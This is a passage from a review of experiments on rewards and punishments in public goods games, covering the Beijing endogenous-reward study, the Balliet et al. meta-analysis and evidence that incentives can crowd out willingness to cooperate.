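In *Endogenous rewards promote cooperation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested a reward system that needs no outside money. They divided 64 students in Beijing into 16 groups of four, which stayed together for 20 rounds. In every round, each student received 20 units and decided how many to contribute to a public good. Each contributed unit paid 0.4 units to every group member, including the contributor, who therefore lost 0.6.

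In the rounds with rewards, the experimenters then took 20 per cent of everyone's income. Each student had 30 points to divide among the other three members of the group, and the experimenters shared out the tax revenue in proportion to the points each student received. Nobody could keep the money by refusing to reward, which removed the usual second-order free-riding. Eight groups played ten rounds without rewards and then ten with them, and the other eight played in the opposite order.

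| Groups | Rounds | Rewards | Average contribution | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First eight | 1–10 | No | 9.25 | 10.91 | 7.59 |
| First eight | 11–20 | Yes | 14.39 | 14.68 | 14.11 |
| Other eight | 1–10 | Yes | 10.71 | 9.97 | 11.46 |
| Other eight | 11–20 | No | 6.58 | 9.14 | 4.03 |

The reported p-value of 0.008 is the smallest possible with eight groups, so every group contributed more with rewards than without. The size of the effect is less clear. In the first ten rounds, before the groups had different histories, those with rewards contributed only 1.5 units more than those without. The contribution level of about 70 per cent that Yang and colleagues highlight comes from groups that had already seen contributions decline without rewards. Groups that started with rewards contributed 54 per cent.

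Students rewarded contributors even though they didn't have to. On average, they gave 15 points to the highest contributor among the other three, 10 to the next and 5 to the lowest. A student who contributed one unit more than the others fell 0.8 behind them after tax and made up about 0.7 of this through rewards. High contributors therefore earned slightly less than average, so imitators would have drifted slowly towards lower contributions. Contributing would have looked better to a learner, because the extra unit lowered its own income by only 0.48 before rewards.

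Self-interest alone cannot explain the highest contributions. Yang and colleagues prove that no common contribution above 11.1 can be a Nash equilibrium of a single round. If the others each contributed 14.39, a student who matched them would earn 28.6, while one who contributed nothing would earn 29.8 even without rewards.

Their explanation is conditional cooperation. They classed 27 of the 64 students as conformists, who adjusted their contributions towards the group's average, and only eight as steady cooperators and seven as steady defectors. In the version of the rule they fitted, people reduce their contributions when they earn less than the others. Without rewards, those who contribute most earn least, so they cut back and the others follow. Rewards close most of this gap in earnings, and contributions can then hold steady or rise. In simulations with parameters close to the estimates,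 contributions in many groups rose with rewards and declined without them.

The experiment shows that such a system can stop the usual decline in contributions for ten rounds. It cannot show where contributions would settle, because the students knew when each part would end and the upward trends exclude the final round. The experimenters did not run a treatment in which they collected the tax and returned it equally, so the design does not fully separate the effect of choosing whom to reward from the effect of the tax.

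### Rewards and punishments compared

Voluntary rewards work less reliably. In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007), a reward moved money from one player to another without increasing the total. According to *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, these rewards raised contributions only temporarily, and Vyrastekova and van Soest found that rewards worked only if recipients gained more than givers paid. Both experiments kept givers anonymous, so players could not build a reputation for rewarding. This fits the models, in which rewards between players disappear unless reputation or the fund's return makes up for their cost.

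Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive interactions promote public cooperation*, let groups of four play for 50 rounds. Rewards and punishments both increased contributions substantially, and groups with rewards earned higher payoffs. The experiment was long enough to rule out an effect that fades after ten rounds, but people who expect to meet again may cooperate for reasons that a model of imitation leaves out.

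*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* is the broadest comparison. In it, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) combined 187 results, 33 of them on rewards. They measured each effect by d, the difference in average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. The overall d for rewards was 0.51. If contributions follow a bell curve, the average person with rewards cooperates more than about 69 per cent of people without them.

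| Experiments | d for rewards | d for punishments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Single round | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Repeated rounds | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Incentive costs the giver | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Incentive is free to give | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Sefton and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Rand and colleagues | 1.41 | 1.61 |

The overall difference between rewards and punishments was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). In single-round games, however, only punishments had an effect clearly above zero. The figures from Sefton and colleagues are too imprecise to rank the two, since both ranges of uncertainty include zero. The effect of their rewards also faded over the ten rounds, which an average does not show.

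Balliet and colleagues suggest that costly incentives work better because people see them as a sign of concern for the group. Only eight results on costly rewards support this, and cost varied along with other features of the experiments. For example, rewards seem to work much better in the United States (0.88) than in the Netherlands (0.16), but all the Dutch reward studies used single-round games with free rewards.

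These effect sizes cannot test the threshold formulas because they do not account for the size of the reward relative to the cost of cooperating. A weak effect may come from a reward smaller than the payoff gap or from people who care little about payoffs. Players in single-round games also have nobody to copy, so these games measure an immediate reaction to an incentive rather than an equilibrium.

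When an institution provides the incentives, punishment seems to have a stronger effect than reward, according to earlier research summarised in *The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game* (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016). In the paper's own analysis of repeated play, however, people on average did not react to rewards or punishments. Self-interest and the behaviour of others were enough to explain how contributions changed. Both results could hold if people respond to the existence of an incentive when they choose how much to contribute, but do not change much after receiving one.

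Higher contributions can be wasteful. The two experiments in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* used public goods that were worth less than they cost. People contributed more to these goods when they could identify and reward one another, even if they understood the waste, because contributing earned them rewards. An institution that judges its rewards by contributions alone could therefore mistake this result for a success.

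There is less evidence on the form of a reward. In *The Effect of Centralized Financial and Social Incentives on Cooperative Behavior*, people contributed 62 per cent of their tokens when incentives depended on chance and 36 per cent without incentives. This comparison does not include a guaranteed reward with the same average value, so it cannot test the prediction that lotteries are weaker. The consistency bonuses of Glaubitz and Fu remain untested with people.

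### When payment replaces willingness

Some people cooperate without being paid, and payment may weaken their reasons for doing so. Balliet and colleagues list several ways this could happen: people may feel less free, trust others less, or start to treat an ethical decision as a business one. The models in the previous sections cannot represent this effect because they only add aθ to a cooperator's payoff.

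Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 but feels worth 0.6, and the player chooses by Blume's log-linear rule with β = 1.

| Situation | Net value of cooperating | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | −0.4 | 40% |
| Reward of 0.5, willingness intact | 0.1 | 52% |
| Reward of 0.5, willingness gone | −0.5 | 38% |
| Reward withdrawn, willingness still gone | −1.0 | 27% |

A small reward could therefore reduce cooperation, and withdrawing it could make matters worse. A reward above 0.6 would still help while it lasted.

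Some experiments have found such reversals. Balliet and colleagues include four comparisons by Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in which people made one decision about hypothetical money. In three of them, the threat of a sanction lowered cooperation, with d between −0.23 and −0.67. There is less evidence that rewards can lower cooperation. Four of the reward comparisons were negative, all in single-round games, and the largest effect, −0.43, was only borderline statistically significant.

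Balliet and colleagues reply that incentives increase cooperation on average, so any loss of willingness must be smaller than the direct gain. This is a good answer for incentives that stay in place, but their analysis gives little evidence about what happens when incentives end, because it compares people who have an incentive with people who do not.

In Beijing, the groups that started with rewards contributed an average of 6.58 after the rewards stopped, compared with 9.25 in the groups that began without rewards. This difference fits the pessimistic view, but contributions in such games usually decline over time, and the lower figure comes from rounds 11 to 20. No group played all 20 rounds without rewards, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to people becoming less willing to contribute.

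Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, found the opposite of displacement. They tested temporary monetary and non-monetary rewards and sanctions. Monetary sanctions led to the highest contributions while they lasted. After the incentives ended, contributions did not immediately return to the level without incentives, and they held up much better after rewards than after sanctions. Lefebvre and Stenger interpret this as delayed reciprocity. A temporary reward may therefore have a lasting effect even in a game without the second stable outcome that the models require, although a slow decline to the original level would look the same at first.

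People's contributions depend both on their willingness to contribute and on what they expect others to do. *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference* separates willingness from expectations by asking participants, before and after 30 rounds of play, how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by the others. A change in these answers would be more direct evidence of displacement than a fall in contributions.

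The kind of reward may matter as well. *Competition for Trophies Triggers Male Generosity* reports an experiment with 152 people in which generous contributors competed for a prize. Cooperation was sustained when the prize was a unique trophy that winners could display, but not when it was an ice cream. If a reward can work through status, recipients may value it far above its price, which in the models would mean a reward efficiency well above 1. But a unique trophy loses that value if everyone receives one, so an institution could not give one to every cooperator the way it would give a per-head reward.
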